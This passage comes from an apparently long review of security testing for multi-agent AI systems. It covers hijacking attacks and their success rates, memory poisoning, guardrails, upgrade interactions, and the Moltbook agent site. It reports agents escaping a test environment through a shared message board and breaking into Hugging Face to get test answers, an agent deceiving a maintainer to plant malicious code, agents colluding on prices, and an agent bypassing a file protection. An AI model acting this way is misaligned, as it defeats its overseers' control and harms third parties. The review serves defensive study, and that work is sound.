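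Nilayam and colleagues tried four kinds of attack message, from a bare wrong answer to an elaborate false derivation, and found no consistent difference in effectiveness. However, they tested only 100 problems per kind, and maths answers are easy to check. The quality of the deception may matter more for a false claim that a supplier has changed banks, which is much harder to check by reasoning alone.

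### A manager choosing among ten answers

In the purchasing service, the coordination agent collects other agents' work and decides what to do with it. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) studies a similar arrangement, in which a manager sends each part of a task to a group of ten agents and combines their answers. An attacker controls two of the ten, and each agent runs on one of six models, chosen at random. The tests covered 500 tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news.

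The attacker practises on a private imitation of the system. A language model writes malicious answers, an imitation manager combines them with honest ones, and another model judges the result and suggests improvements. This repeats for up to 15 rounds. Against existing ways of combining answers, the attack succeeded in up to 100 per cent of tasks. When the manager simply summarised the answers to news tasks, the attacker made the final answer wrong 61 per cent of the time and imposed a chosen wrong answer 49 per cent of the time. The attacker did not know the honest answers, the manager's model or how the manager combined answers.

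Wang and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often as the number of underlying models rose. The attacker knew the manager's model and how it combined answers, but not the honest agents' answers. The effect is probably because the attacker has to guess those answers to practise the attack, and agents on several models are harder to imitate than copies of one. If so, the benefit should shrink when an attacker can read the agents' messages.

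In the main defence, software converts every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, measures how similar the answers are, and selects the one closest to its six nearest neighbours. With this rule, the attacks succeeded in almost no tasks, even when the attacker knew everything about the system and designed the attack for it, so the defence does not rely on secrecy. Because the agents ran on six models, the result also shows that honest answers from different models can be similar enough for the rule to work.

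The proof behind the rule gives a weaker guarantee than the experiments suggest. If two of ten agents are malicious and every honest answer has a similarity of at least 0.95 to the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match, the proof guarantees only that the selected answer has a similarity of at least about 0.49. If the company sets the rule to tolerate four malicious agents, the same calculation gives no useful guarantee. Similarity of meaning may also be the wrong test for payments, because the software could rate two messages that differ only in the account number as almost identical.

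A mix of models helps such a rule withstand an attack that works on every agent running on one model. If all ten agents run on that model, the attacker controls all ten answers. If each agent's model is drawn at random from six, as in the experiment, the number of agents the attacker controls exceeds the rule's limit of two about 22 per cent of the time. If the operator instead spreads the agents as evenly as possible across the six models, no model runs more than two agents, so an attack on any one model stays within the limit.

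### The danger of sameness

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes what can happen when every agent runs on the same model. In one experiment, 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their separate copies of the code the same name. In another, agents shared a computer system with limited capacity and sent it requests up to 30 times a second. One agent checking too often would have been a nuisance, but because they all made the same decision, the system became nearly useless. In one run, it accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

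Similar agents can also cooperate against somebody else's interests. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods at prices they chose, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They also matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list when they had no direct channel. If the suppliers' agents in the purchasing example all ran on one model, the company might pay too much even though no agent had deceived it or broken into anything.

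Agreement among copies can also be uninformative. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew facts the others lacked. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups on the other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. In the Claude town, 98 per cent of the 332 votes on proposals were in favour, compared with about 55 per cent in the mixed town. Many of those proposals may have deserved support, but a company would not want new bank accounts checked by agents that approve nearly everything.

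None of Anthropic's experiments combined different models in one group, so they do not show that doing so would have avoided these failures. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude. Different contexts may produce some variety even among agents that run on the same model. When Anthropic used two sets of such agents to search software for security flaws, the agents in one set worked together and chose where to look, while those in the other worked separately on assigned areas. The first set found 266 flaws and the second found 21, with only 12 in common.

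Different language models do not seem to fail independently either. The separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment did not. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks from their hijacking competition, at least a third of those developed against other models also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An operator who buys three models from three companies gets some protection from shared weaknesses, but less than if the models failed independently.

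### When a mix helps and when it hurts

Whether diversity helps depends on how many agents have to fail before something bad happens. Suppose two robust models from different developers each fail on 1 per cent of attacks, and a third, weaker model fails on 8 per cent. The table compares three copies of one robust model with a mix of all three, under two rules for approving a payment.

| Agents | Any one can approve | Two of three must approve |
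|---|---|---|
| Three copies of a robust model that always fail together | 1% | 1% |
| Three different models that fail independently | 9.8% | 0.17% |
| Three different models, where the weaker one falls for everything that fools either of the others, and no attack fools both robust ones | 8% | 2% |

If any one agent can approve a payment, the attacker needs to fool only the weakest, and adding a weaker model raises the risk at least eightfold. If two must agree, the same mix can cut the risk to about a sixth. But the mix can also double the risk, as in the bottom row, where every attack that fools one of the robust agents also fools the weak one and so wins two votes. Voting therefore protects best when the models are about equally robust and have different weaknesses. The company can measure each model's robustness separately, but it has to test all three on the same attacks to find out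 whether they fall for the same ones.

An aggressive agent can be the weakest member in the same way. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model conflicting orders about which programming language to use for a shared system, and repeated this 120 times for each model. Copies of Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out or with no settlement. Because a truce needs every agent's consent and a single agent can lock out the rest, a group of mostly peaceful models might behave like its most aggressive member, although Anthropic did not test this.

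People can also deliberately exploit differences between models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in 2024 that a person could misuse models in combination even when each was judged safe separately. A person combined the models in that work, but the later experiments put different models in direct contact, where one agent can influence another without a person passing on each message.

Mixing models also makes a population harder to assure. The purchasing company has four possible assignments of models to check if it runs all six agents on one of its four models, but 4,096 if it chooses a model for each agent separately. Most of the extra checking comes from the freedom to change the mix, since a company that fixes one mix has only one assignment to check. It could, for example, run three approving agents on three comparably robust models and use the most robust model for any agent that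 can cause harm alone. The suppliers would still release new versions on their own schedules, and each release would replace part of the mix that the company had checked.

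## Experiments that change configuration, version or stored state

Whether old test results remain valid after an upgrade depends on more than the new version. In the only experiment that compared upgrading single agents with upgrading groups, the newer models improved considerably more alone than together.

### Upgrading one agent and upgrading a group

*From Monoliths to Swarms* compares a web agent that has every tool with a group of seven specialist agents that divide the same tools and task among themselves. The model, task and browser stay the same within each comparison. The researchers used an older and a newer model from each of Anthropic and OpenAI. In one scenario the attacker tried to obtain a stored password, and in another the data that keep a user logged in. The table gives the share of runs in which the attacker obtained the complete password or login data, based on 36 runs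 per figure.

| Model | Password, one agent | Password, group | Login data, one agent | Login data, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 100% | 6% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% | 75% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 69% | 58% | 67% |

Each developer's upgrade appears in both scenarios, giving four comparisons. In all four, the upgrade improved results more for a single agent than for a group, although in the Claude password comparison the difference is a single run. The upgrade from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 seems to have made the group worse at protecting login data and the single agent better, but neither change is large enough on 36 runs to rule out chance.

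The most likely explanation is that context is lost as agents pass a request along. In the password scenario, several agents each reword the request before it reaches the agent that holds the password, which is told only that a colleague needs it. The purchasing service's payment agent has similarly little context.

GPT-5.2 is an exception to the pattern, since its group leaked login data less often than its single agent. In 22 of 26 failed attacks on the GPT groups, an agent had wrongly concluded that the group lacked a tool it needed, so caution does not explain most of these failures. Fixing this fault would probably raise the attack success rate.

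### Why the two effects cannot be added

Two factors interact if the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Suppose a company runs a single agent on GPT-5.2, which leaks the password in 100 per cent of runs. It tests the upgrade on that agent and sees the rate fall by 89 points, to 11 per cent. It separately tests a group on the old version and sees a fall of 8 points, to 92 per cent. If the effects simply added up, an upgraded group would leak in

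100 − 89 − 8 = 3 per cent of runs.

The true figure was 69 per cent. The 66-point difference is the interaction effect, and it is far too large to be chance. Part of it is a ceiling effect, because GPT-5.2 already leaked every time on its own and grouping could not raise that rate. A tester who saw only the old version would have concluded that grouping was harmless.

The figures of 11 and 69 per cent also pool three configurations, with 12 runs of each. In the standard configuration, GPT-5.4 never leaked alone and leaked in 11 of 12 runs as a group. With extra security instructions, it leaked in 0 runs alone and 7 as a group. With a feature that makes agents write a plan before acting, it leaked in 4 runs alone and 7 as a group, so planning may have made leaks more likely for the single agent and less likely for the group. Twelve runs are too few to be sure of either change, but grouping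 raised the leak rate in all three configurations, by 92, 58 and 25 points respectively.

### Instructions that protect some models

The extra instructions told agents, among other things, to treat text on web pages as untrusted. Against the password attack, they cut the group's leak rate from 100 to 75 per cent on GPT-5.2 and from 92 to 58 per cent on GPT-5.4, but barely changed it on either Claude model. Against the login attack, they stopped every leak from Sonnet 4.6, both alone and in a group. They also stopped every leak from Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 working alone, but groups running on those two models still leaked.

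A third attack makes two agents send each other requests in a loop until the run crashes, so tests of a single agent could not have found this weakness. In the standard configuration, the attack succeeded in 100 per cent of runs on Sonnet 4.5, and the instructions reduced that to 8 per cent. The instructions helped much less on the GPT models, where they reduced the success rate from 83 to 67 per cent and from 58 to 42 per cent. The attack never succeeded on Sonnet 4.6.

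The value of the instructions therefore depends on the combination of model, arrangement and attack, not just on whether the model is Claude or GPT. The study covers only four models and one kind of group.

### The same label in different agent software

Agents often have only a written claim to tell them who sent a message. *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) tested whether labelling messages from other agents as untrusted makes a model refuse malicious ones. Han tested 15 pairings of three agent programs with five Chinese models. A weak label only identified the message as coming from another agent, while a strong one also included a warning against following the message's instructions. In half the runs, the attacker falsely claimed that the message came directly from the user.

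The table gives the share of runs in which the model complied with at least part of the malicious request, even if other software then blocked it. Each figure covers 100 runs, 20 on each model.

| Agent software | Weak label | Strong label | Weak label, false sender | Strong label, false sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42% | 13% | 49% | 52% |
| OpenClaw | 69% | 28% | 86% | 23% |
| Hermes | 72% | 34% | 71% | 52% |

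When the attacker did not lie about the sender, the strong label beat the weak one by 29 to 41 points in all three programs. When the attacker did lie, the strong label's advantage was 63 points in OpenClaw, 19 in Hermes and zero in Claude Code. Anyone who had tested the label only in OpenClaw would have thought it protected against lies about the sender.

The models differed even more. With the strong label and no false sender, the rate was zero for GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max, 10 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 53 per cent for MiniMax-M3 and 62 per cent for Kimi-K2.7-Code. The average of 25 per cent is not close to any of these. Results also varied within a single model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro started at 10 per cent in both Claude Code and OpenClaw, but with the false claim its rate was 85 per cent in Claude Code and 5 per cent in OpenClaw. These last figures come from 20 runs each, but a gap of 80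 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

The label also blocked harmless work more often in some pairings of program and model than in others. Han asked agents to register a harmless calculator, which involves changing a settings file. In OpenClaw, the label prevented none of these registrations. In Claude Code, it cut the completion rate from 95 to 15 per cent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 100 per cent to zero with GLM-5.3. MiniMax-M3 still completed the task every time, in several runs by bypassing Claude Code's protection of the file.

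The three programs differ in permissions, built-in instructions and memory, so the experiment cannot show which of these matters. The results may also depend on when the test is run. When Han repeated an earlier test of OpenClaw without labels, the share of attacks that extracted secret data had risen from 35 to 73 per cent, although none of the five suppliers had announced a new release. Han's possible causes include silent updates and a changed output limit in one pairing. If silent updates were responsible, a company could record the version of every model it runs and still not know when its test results stopped being valid.

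### A small average effect

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a pre-registered experiment, gave six models the same test questions directly and through three kinds of agent software, and scored about 60,000 answers. The choice of software appeared to matter little, explaining only 0.5 per cent of the variation in scores, and two of the three kinds changed the average by less than 2 points.

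The average change was small partly because increases and decreases cancelled out. The third kind of software splits a question among several workers and combines their answers. On questions that test whether a model flatters the user, this software lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. Some of this may come from the test rather than the models, because most workers did not see the multiple-choice options after the split, and format alone can move scores by 5 to 20 points. Gringras measured bias, truthfulness and similar qualities rather than resistance to attack. Even so, a company that read only the average would have concluded that it could ignore the software.

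### One guardrail across several models

A guardrail that runs outside the agents is more likely to keep working after an upgrade to them, because the upgrade does not change the guardrail. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes one that inspects what agents read, which tools they call and what they send one another, and enforces rules about each agent's role. A separate model, Gemma 4, makes the judgements that require understanding language, whichever model the agents run on.

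Researchers at Oracle tested the defence on agents running on three models, using six collections of attacks. The table also includes a simpler defence that only marks untrusted text with delimiters.

| Attack success rate | GPT-5.6-Terra | Muse-Glimmer-30B | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks, no defence | 27.1% | 30.6% | 30.9% |
| All attacks, MAS-Guard | 4.8% | 4.2% | 8.8% |
| All attacks, delimiters | 9.0% | 10.4% | 26.2% |
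| Attacks that spread between agents, no defence | 24.0% | 40.0% | 58.1% |
| Attacks that spread between agents, MAS-Guard | 11.0% | 7.9% | 26.6% |

MAS-Guard helped on all three models and barely reduced the number of harmless tasks that agents completed. But Grok-4.3 was still hijacked by more than a quarter of the attacks that spread between agents, about as often as GPT-5.6-Terra with no defence. The delimiters worked well on two models and poorly on the third.

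The overall averages make the three models look more alike than they are. About 35 per cent of the attacks are meant to make a model spend time on needless reasoning, and Grok-4.3 resisted all of these with no defence. Without these attacks, the undefended attack success rates were about 23, 27 and 48 per cent, and MAS-Guard reduced them to about 7, 6 and 14 per cent. Grok-4.3's resistance also explains much of the delimiters' poor result on that model, since they helped the other two models most against these attacks.

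*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that learns what harmless traffic in a group of agents looks like, predicts how each new message would affect the agents, and blocks or replaces messages whose predicted effect is unusual. In groups of eight agents on GPT-4o-mini, the software cut the average attack success rate from 34.6 to 5.4 per cent. With the software in place, rates ranged from zero for messages altered in transit to 9.6 per cent for attacks through tools. The paper reports similarly low rates on three other models, all now old. Because the software learns from a group's normal traffic, an upgrade that changes how agents write to one another might cause false alarms until somebody retrains it.

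In both sets of experiments, all the agents in a group ran on the same model, so the results support moving a guardrail from one uniform group to another. They do not show how well it would protect a mixed group.

### What agents remember

The chemistry laboratory experiment showed that a false memory of refusing an attack can make agents safer, but Han's memory experiment shows that memory can also make them much less safe. Each agent received a record of an earlier request of the same type that had succeeded, a record of one that had failed, or both.

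| Memory | Went along with the attack |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Earlier failure | 6% |
| Earlier success | 81% |
| Both, success recorded first | 41% |
| Both, failure recorded first | 44% |

One stored success undid most of the strong label's protection. With the strong label and no false sender, the rate rose from 10 to 80 per cent in Claude Code and from 10 to 50 per cent in OpenClaw. Two opposite memories usually cancelled out, but in OpenClaw with the weak label they left the rate at 80 or 90 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for an agent with no memory. Han ran this experiment only on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 20 runs for each combination of settings and memory. Han also chose the settings partly for their extreme results in the main experiment, and such results tend to be less extreme when repeated.

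How well a memory defence works also depends on the model. In *SAFE-Mem* (2026), attacks through memory succeeded 26.7 per cent of the time on GPT-5.6-Terra and 49.8 per cent on GPT-4o-mini. Among defences that filter memories by content, the best one on the first model was not the best on the second, and each still let through about half the attacks. SAFE-Mem restricts what a memory is authorised to do, and reduced the rates to 2.6 and 6.2 per cent. Discarding everything that came from outside worked about as well, but agents could then recall only 9.6 per cent of what they should have.

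Memory can cause leaks without an attacker. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had stored only harmless work. The researchers saved copies of the memory at different lengths and put the same questions to an agent with each copy and to one without memory. They needed this comparison because counting leaks over time would not have isolated the effect of memory. When they ran an assistant through an Enron mailbox from the months before the energy company collapsed, violations increased with or without memory because the emails themselves were becoming more sensitive. For office assistants, they counted a violation only if the agent without memory had answered safely and they could trace the unsafe content to the memory.

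The test questions were chosen because they tend to cause trouble. Assistants that searched their whole history broke the rules more often as that history grew, reaching rates of 30 to 50 per cent. The rate for an assistant that kept only recent exchanges mostly stayed between 10 and 20 per cent. Shuffling the history did not stop the rise, so the amount stored mattered more than the order.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues then gave coding agents up to 20,000 tokens (roughly 15,000 words) of routine notes. In all seven pairings of model and software, longer notes led agents to expose passwords and keys more often. GPT-5.4's exposure rate reached 10 per cent in OpenClaw and 30 per cent in another program, SecLaw. The researchers interpret this gap as an interaction between model and software, but it is a difference of only four tasks out of 20. No agent pointed out that it was doing something unsafe.

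This is a problem for the purchasing company, whose tests treat "ordinary" memory as a single value. An agent that passes with a week of honest records may fail with a year of them. The tests also need to span several sessions, because an agent can act on a planted note long after reading it. *Bad Memory* (2026) does this by running an attack, then a harmless session, then the same attack again.

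### Testing one change at a time

The usual way to check a change is to alter one thing and hold the rest constant. For the purchasing service, this would take one test of the current set-up and 60 more that each change a single setting of a single agent. Those 61 tests would cover just under half of all pairs of values. Because they would never combine two changes, they could not have revealed the upgraded group that leaked 69 per cent of the time. A covering array would include all the pairs, probably in fewer tests.

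Much of the available evidence comes from experiments that vary the model or another factor, but not both. OpenAI's published scores for GPT-5.4-thinking and GPT-5.5 compare two versions but do not vary how the agents are arranged. Han's memory experiment uses one model, so it cannot show whether a stored success would do as much harm with another. *From Monoliths to Swarms* and the tests of MAS-Guard combine changes of model with changes to other factors, but they change the model for every agent at once. None of these experiments upgrades one agent in a group and leaves the others on the old version, though any company that upgrades its agents one by one will run such a mixture during the upgrade.

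## Records from deployed systems of upgrades, open agent networks and incidents

Engineers have managed mixed software versions for decades, because they rarely upgrade all the machines at once when a service runs on hundreds of them. Their records are older and better than those available for AI agents, but they cover reliability rather than attacks.

### Upgrade failures in ordinary distributed systems

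*Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) examines 123 failures from the public bug reports of eight widely used systems that store or process data across many machines. It includes only failures that needed an upgrade to occur, which excludes ordinary faults in the new version.

In 77 of the 123 cases (63 per cent), the old and new versions relied on incompatible assumptions about data that passed between them. Most of the others came from the upgrade procedure itself. In one, a program waited 30 seconds for a machine to restart, but an upgrade took longer, so the program treated the machine as permanently broken.

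All but 14 of these failures occurred between consecutive major or minor versions, and 11 of those 14 needed versions two apart. One failure took three machines to reproduce, and the rest took at most two. Close to 90 per cent did not depend on timing, so they happened whenever the versions involved ran the workload that triggered the failure.

If agents behaved the same way, the purchasing company could test its upgrades with six tests instead of one for each of the 64 patterns. Those six tests would cover every combination of versions for each pair of agents.

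Those six tests would still miss many failures if each began with freshly installed agents. In 60 per cent of the incompatible cases, the new version misread a file that the old version had written. This is the main reason why 57 per cent of all the failures could occur on a single machine. Mixed versions can therefore cause failures even after every agent has been upgraded, because the old versions' notes are still in memory. To test for this, the company has to let the old agents write notes as they work, then upgrade them and continue the test.

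Upgrade failures that need few versions and machines to reproduce can still take many tests to find. Zhang and colleagues built a tool that reruns developers' existing tests during an upgrade, and it found 20 unknown failures in four systems. But *UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) reports that this tool can trigger only a third of the failures in the 2021 study, because the tests it reuses have gaps. Han and colleagues' own tool generates new workloads and found 15 more incompatibilities. Their paper also describes an older bug that made a database return the wrong rows only if somebody had deleted a table's last column and a row ended exactly at the edge of a storage block, so a tester using the right two versions with any other table would have missed it.

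### Why free text may fail differently

About two thirds of the incompatibilities involved data in a format that one version could not read correctly. Such failures tend to be noticeable, and 70 per cent of all the upgrade failures had obvious symptoms, such as a crash or a fatal error. However, a language model does not crash when another agent's note has an unfamiliar layout; it interprets the note, correctly or not, and acts on that interpretation.

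In the remaining third, which are probably a better guide to agents, the new version could read the data but interpreted it differently. Suppose the purchasing company's old negotiation agent wrote "supplier confirmed" only after the finance department had approved an account, and the new version writes it as soon as the seller replies. The payment agent, still on its old version, would then pay without that approval, and nothing in the logs would look like an error.

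Ordinary systems guard against this by attaching a version number to stored data and messages, so the receiver can check how to interpret them. Agents could label their notes in the same way, but somebody would also have to know what had changed between the two versions, and no supplier publishes a list of the phrases its new model uses differently.

Most of the eight systems also had only two or three types of machine, while the purchasing service has six roles. A bad pair of agent versions may also fail only occasionally.

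### Counting the agents on Moltbook

The purchasing company can at least list its agents' versions, but nobody could list those of the agents on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents only that opened on 28 January 2026. Most of these agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers and connect to a model of their choice.

Several groups tried to measure this population. The security firm Wiz found Moltbook's database open to anyone and described its contents in *Hacking Moltbook*. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, analysed the timing of posts. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, searched agents' introductions for model names. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) studied how agents share skills.

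| What was counted | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 171,700 | Lin and colleagues |
| Registered agents | 1.5 million | Wiz |
| Registered agents | 2.45 million | *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* |
| Human owners | About 17,000 | Wiz |
| Accounts active in the first 14 days | 55,932 | Li |
| Accounts with at least five posts in that time | 9,838 | Li |
| Agents whose introduction named a model family | About 1,290 | Lin and colleagues |

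The number of registrations means very little, because one owner could create any number of agents with a short script. Owners averaged 88 agents each, and an attacker could have registered a majority of the agents in an afternoon.

The mix of models is almost as uncertain. Of the roughly 1,290 agents that named a model family, 1,014 named Claude, and a few dozen each named Gemini, Llama or MiniMax. These counts cover less than 1 per cent of registered agents, so they may not show which developer's models dominate overall. Most introductions named no model, or only OpenClaw. Keyword matching can also count a passing mention of Claude as a description of the agent. Outsiders cannot look up which models an agent uses. According to *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026), one agent may use several, and its configuration files stay on its owner's computer.

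### Attacks and leaks in the open

For Moltbook's first few days, anyone could read and change the database its agents depended on. The security firm Wiz could have taken over any account, and it changed a live post to prove it had access. Some private messages contained working credentials for other services. Moltbook's maintainers fixed the vulnerabilities within hours of Wiz's report. The failure came from the database that all the agents shared, not from differences between them. It also makes posts from those days less reliable as evidence, since nobody can be sure that the agent named on a post wrote it.

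*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026), the largest study of hostile content, used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from the site's first 17 days. The model labelled 18.3 per cent of them harmful. Most of those fell into a "manipulative" category on which the model and human reviewers often disagreed, so the figure for malicious posts, 1.5 per cent, is more dependable. A security specialist reviewed the malicious posts, which included attempts to steal credentials and to persuade agents to run commands or install untrusted add-ons. At that rate, an agent that reads 50 randomly chosen posts has a 53 per cent chance of reading at least one malicious post.

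Other counts are less strict. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found language that could prompt another agent to act in 18.4 per cent of 39,026 posts, but ordinary advice can also contain such language. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports 25,376 potential security issues, of which only 572 matched the pattern of an access key and 6,128 were references to agents' instructions or configuration files. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) also found keys and password-like strings that agents had posted publicly. Most of these studies cover the same few weeks and many of the same posts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

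All these figures describe what accounts posted. They do not measure how many agents obeyed a malicious post, the number an operator would most like to know.

A flaw in OpenClaw exposes its users whether their agents run on Claude or Gemini, so the variety of models on Moltbook does not reduce this risk. Researchers filed 470 security advisories against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026). The number partly reflects how many people were looking for flaws, since the first 73 advisories came from a single coordinated audit. OpenClaw's developers cannot make thousands of independent owners install a fix. Techzine reported that most installations found in one scan predated the January release that fixed several serious flaws.

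In that scan, the security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 installations reachable from the internet and judged 63 per cent of the deployments it observed vulnerable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports from late March of more than 500,000 reachable installations, with over 15,000 (roughly 3 per cent) directly exploitable. OpenClaw's rapid growth and the broader meaning of "vulnerable" may explain some of the difference, but the share of these agents that an attacker could take over remains uncertain.

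### Telling agents from people

Moltbook had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI, so some of its posts came from people. Li tried to tell the two apart by the timing of their posts. OpenClaw agents usually check the site on a schedule, every four hours or more. Li measured the gaps between each account's posts and divided their standard deviation by their mean. A low ratio means regular posting, which Li took as a sign of an autonomous agent, and a high ratio suggests that a person was prompting the agent.

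Of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts, 15.3 per cent had a ratio below 0.5 and looked autonomous, 54.8 per cent had a ratio above 1 and looked human-influenced, and the remaining 29.9 per cent were unclear.

The figure for autonomous agents is probably too low. Suppose an agent wakes exactly every four hours and posts with probability p each time, with no person involved. Its ratio is √(1 − p). If it posts at half its wakings, it scores 0.71 and counts as unclear. To score below 0.5, it must post more than three quarters of the time. If its owner also shuts the laptop every weekend, the ratio can rise above 1, and the agent then counts as human-influenced. *Autoreflection* (2026) makes a similar objection and adds that agents also wake when somebody mentions them and stall when their owner's credit runs out. It accepts that regular timing shows automation, though a person's script can post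 regularly too.

Li's best evidence that irregular timing indicates human involvement comes from an outage. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours after the database problem, and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after it returned, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Accounts with irregular timing therefore seem to have had more attentive owners, but an attentive owner may reconnect an agent without writing its posts. Li's two other signals of human involvement, the wording of posts and the owners' profiles, showed no association with timing.

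A malicious instruction is dangerous to the agent that reads it whoever wrote it, so 10a Labs argues that authorship hardly matters for security. Authorship does matter a good deal to anyone who wants to use Moltbook as evidence of how agents treat one another. Li found that four accounts had produced 32 per cent of all comments, and 10a Labs recorded bursts of about 5,000 posts in a minute. A handful of people with scripts could account for much of what looks like crowd behaviour.

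### Three incidents

William Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a Cooperative AI Foundation review from August 2026, covers three cases in which groups of agents took serious actions that somebody should have prevented. Its first two lessons, that safe agents can form an unsafe group and that copies of one model may all fail together, have different implications for a mixed population.

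The largest incident began at OpenAI, which in July 2026 was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work separately, without free access to the internet. They found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store, then escaped through flaws in the store and broke into some systems at the AI company Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to their tests. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used the store as a message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 joined the attack.

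OpenAI's technical report names two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that was responsible for most of the activity. Copies of the research model would probably have done much the same without GPT-5.6 Sol. The most important differences between the agents seem to have been in what each had found. One found 14 exposed credentials and posted them for the rest, and others reused techniques their peers had worked out. Still, the record doesn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol supplied something the other agents needed.

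It is also uncertain how much the agents influenced one another. Some gave their peers' participation as a reason to continue. But William Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to discover the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the agents on the board may have been inclined to misbehave anyway.

The second incident took place at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also during a test of hacking ability with open internet access and some safety filters off. According to an AISI statement quoted by Cyber Daily, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project by deceiving its maintainer. AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison, says that the attempts failed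 and that AISI knew of no resulting harm.

The models plainly differed here, with counts of 17 and 2, but comparing their rates would require knowing how many runs each model had. The difference also doesn't suggest that a mixture of models was needed. Copies of Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories across runs that were meant to be separate, and used accounts that other agents had created.

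People were to blame in the third case. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a hacking group had used Claude for espionage by having it split the work into harmless-looking pieces and hand them to other Claude agents. The agents all ran on Claude but had different instructions and information, so refusals and monitoring that looked at one piece at a time failed. Standardising on a single model would not have made a company any safer from this attack.

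None of the three incidents clearly required different models, and all three involved agents with different information or tasks. They don't show that mixing models is harmless, because two happened in laboratories' own tests and in the third the attackers had chosen one model. Populations that combine several developers' models may have had fewer chances to fail where someone could investigate.

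### What a record can establish

One well-documented failure is enough to show that a failure can happen outside a planned experiment. OpenAI's test relied on the false assumption that agents in separate environments could not affect one another. Anyone who calculates a failure rate from thousands of supposedly independent runs now has reason to check whether the agents could have left each other notes.

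Calculating a failure rate from such records is much harder, because it requires knowing how many agents or upgrades could have failed but did not. Zhang and colleagues found that 63 per cent of upgrade bugs with known versions were discovered only after release, but nobody counted the upgrades that went smoothly. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were 58 per cent of those that used the message board, not of all agents under test. Many of them built on the same few discoveries, so they cannot be counted as 700 separate failures.

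AISI's 10 runs in 122 give a rate of 8 per cent. The true rate would plausibly lie between 4 and 15 per cent if the runs were independent, but they were not fully independent, because some agents used what others had left behind. The rate also comes from hacking tests with filters off, so a company with ordinary safeguards and an ordinary purchasing task can't use it.

The records also omit failures that nobody noticed. AISI's *Incident Report* says that its security team spotted unusual data transfers, so a less conspicuous agent might have gone unnoticed. OpenAI had warnings for weeks. An internal team saw agents using a message board in May, and in late June responders traced an alert to one and advised that the test need not stop. The company shut down the compromised store in early July, but those leading the incident response did not yet understand that the agents' communication mattered.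 Three days later the agents had a new board. OpenAI missed this despite having full access to its own logs, so the owners of OpenClaw agents have presumably missed a great deal.

Records also cannot isolate a cause, because nobody held other factors constant. The OpenAI incident combined an unreleased model, missing safeguards, a shared store and agents that had encountered an earlier message board during training. William Anderson reports that OpenAI also believes training agents to take orders from a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to others. Any of these factors may have been necessary for the incident to occur. METR, the research organisation that investigated the incident with Redwood Research, wants experiments that leave out parts of a model's training data to see whether the behaviour persists, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges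 independent root cause investigations*.

Investigating an incident in a mixed population would also call for rerunning it with one agent's model, version or memory changed, which is possible only if somebody recorded these details for each agent at the time. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends deciding in advance what developers and operators must keep for investigators. The purchasing company could easily save its agents' versions, settings and notes every day. Moltbook could not have done so, because its agents' configurations were on thousands of private computers.

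## What reviews of agent security testing found and what official guidance asks for

Rerunning a failure in a mixed population requires knowing which agents were in it. Researchers know this about the populations they build for tests, but often leave it out of their papers. In their September 2026 review of 197 works, Yang and colleagues audited the 44 whose main contribution is to evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Only 32 give information about the models, and only 18 give the exact number of agents. Some of the gaps might be filled by published code or data, which 31 of the works mention.

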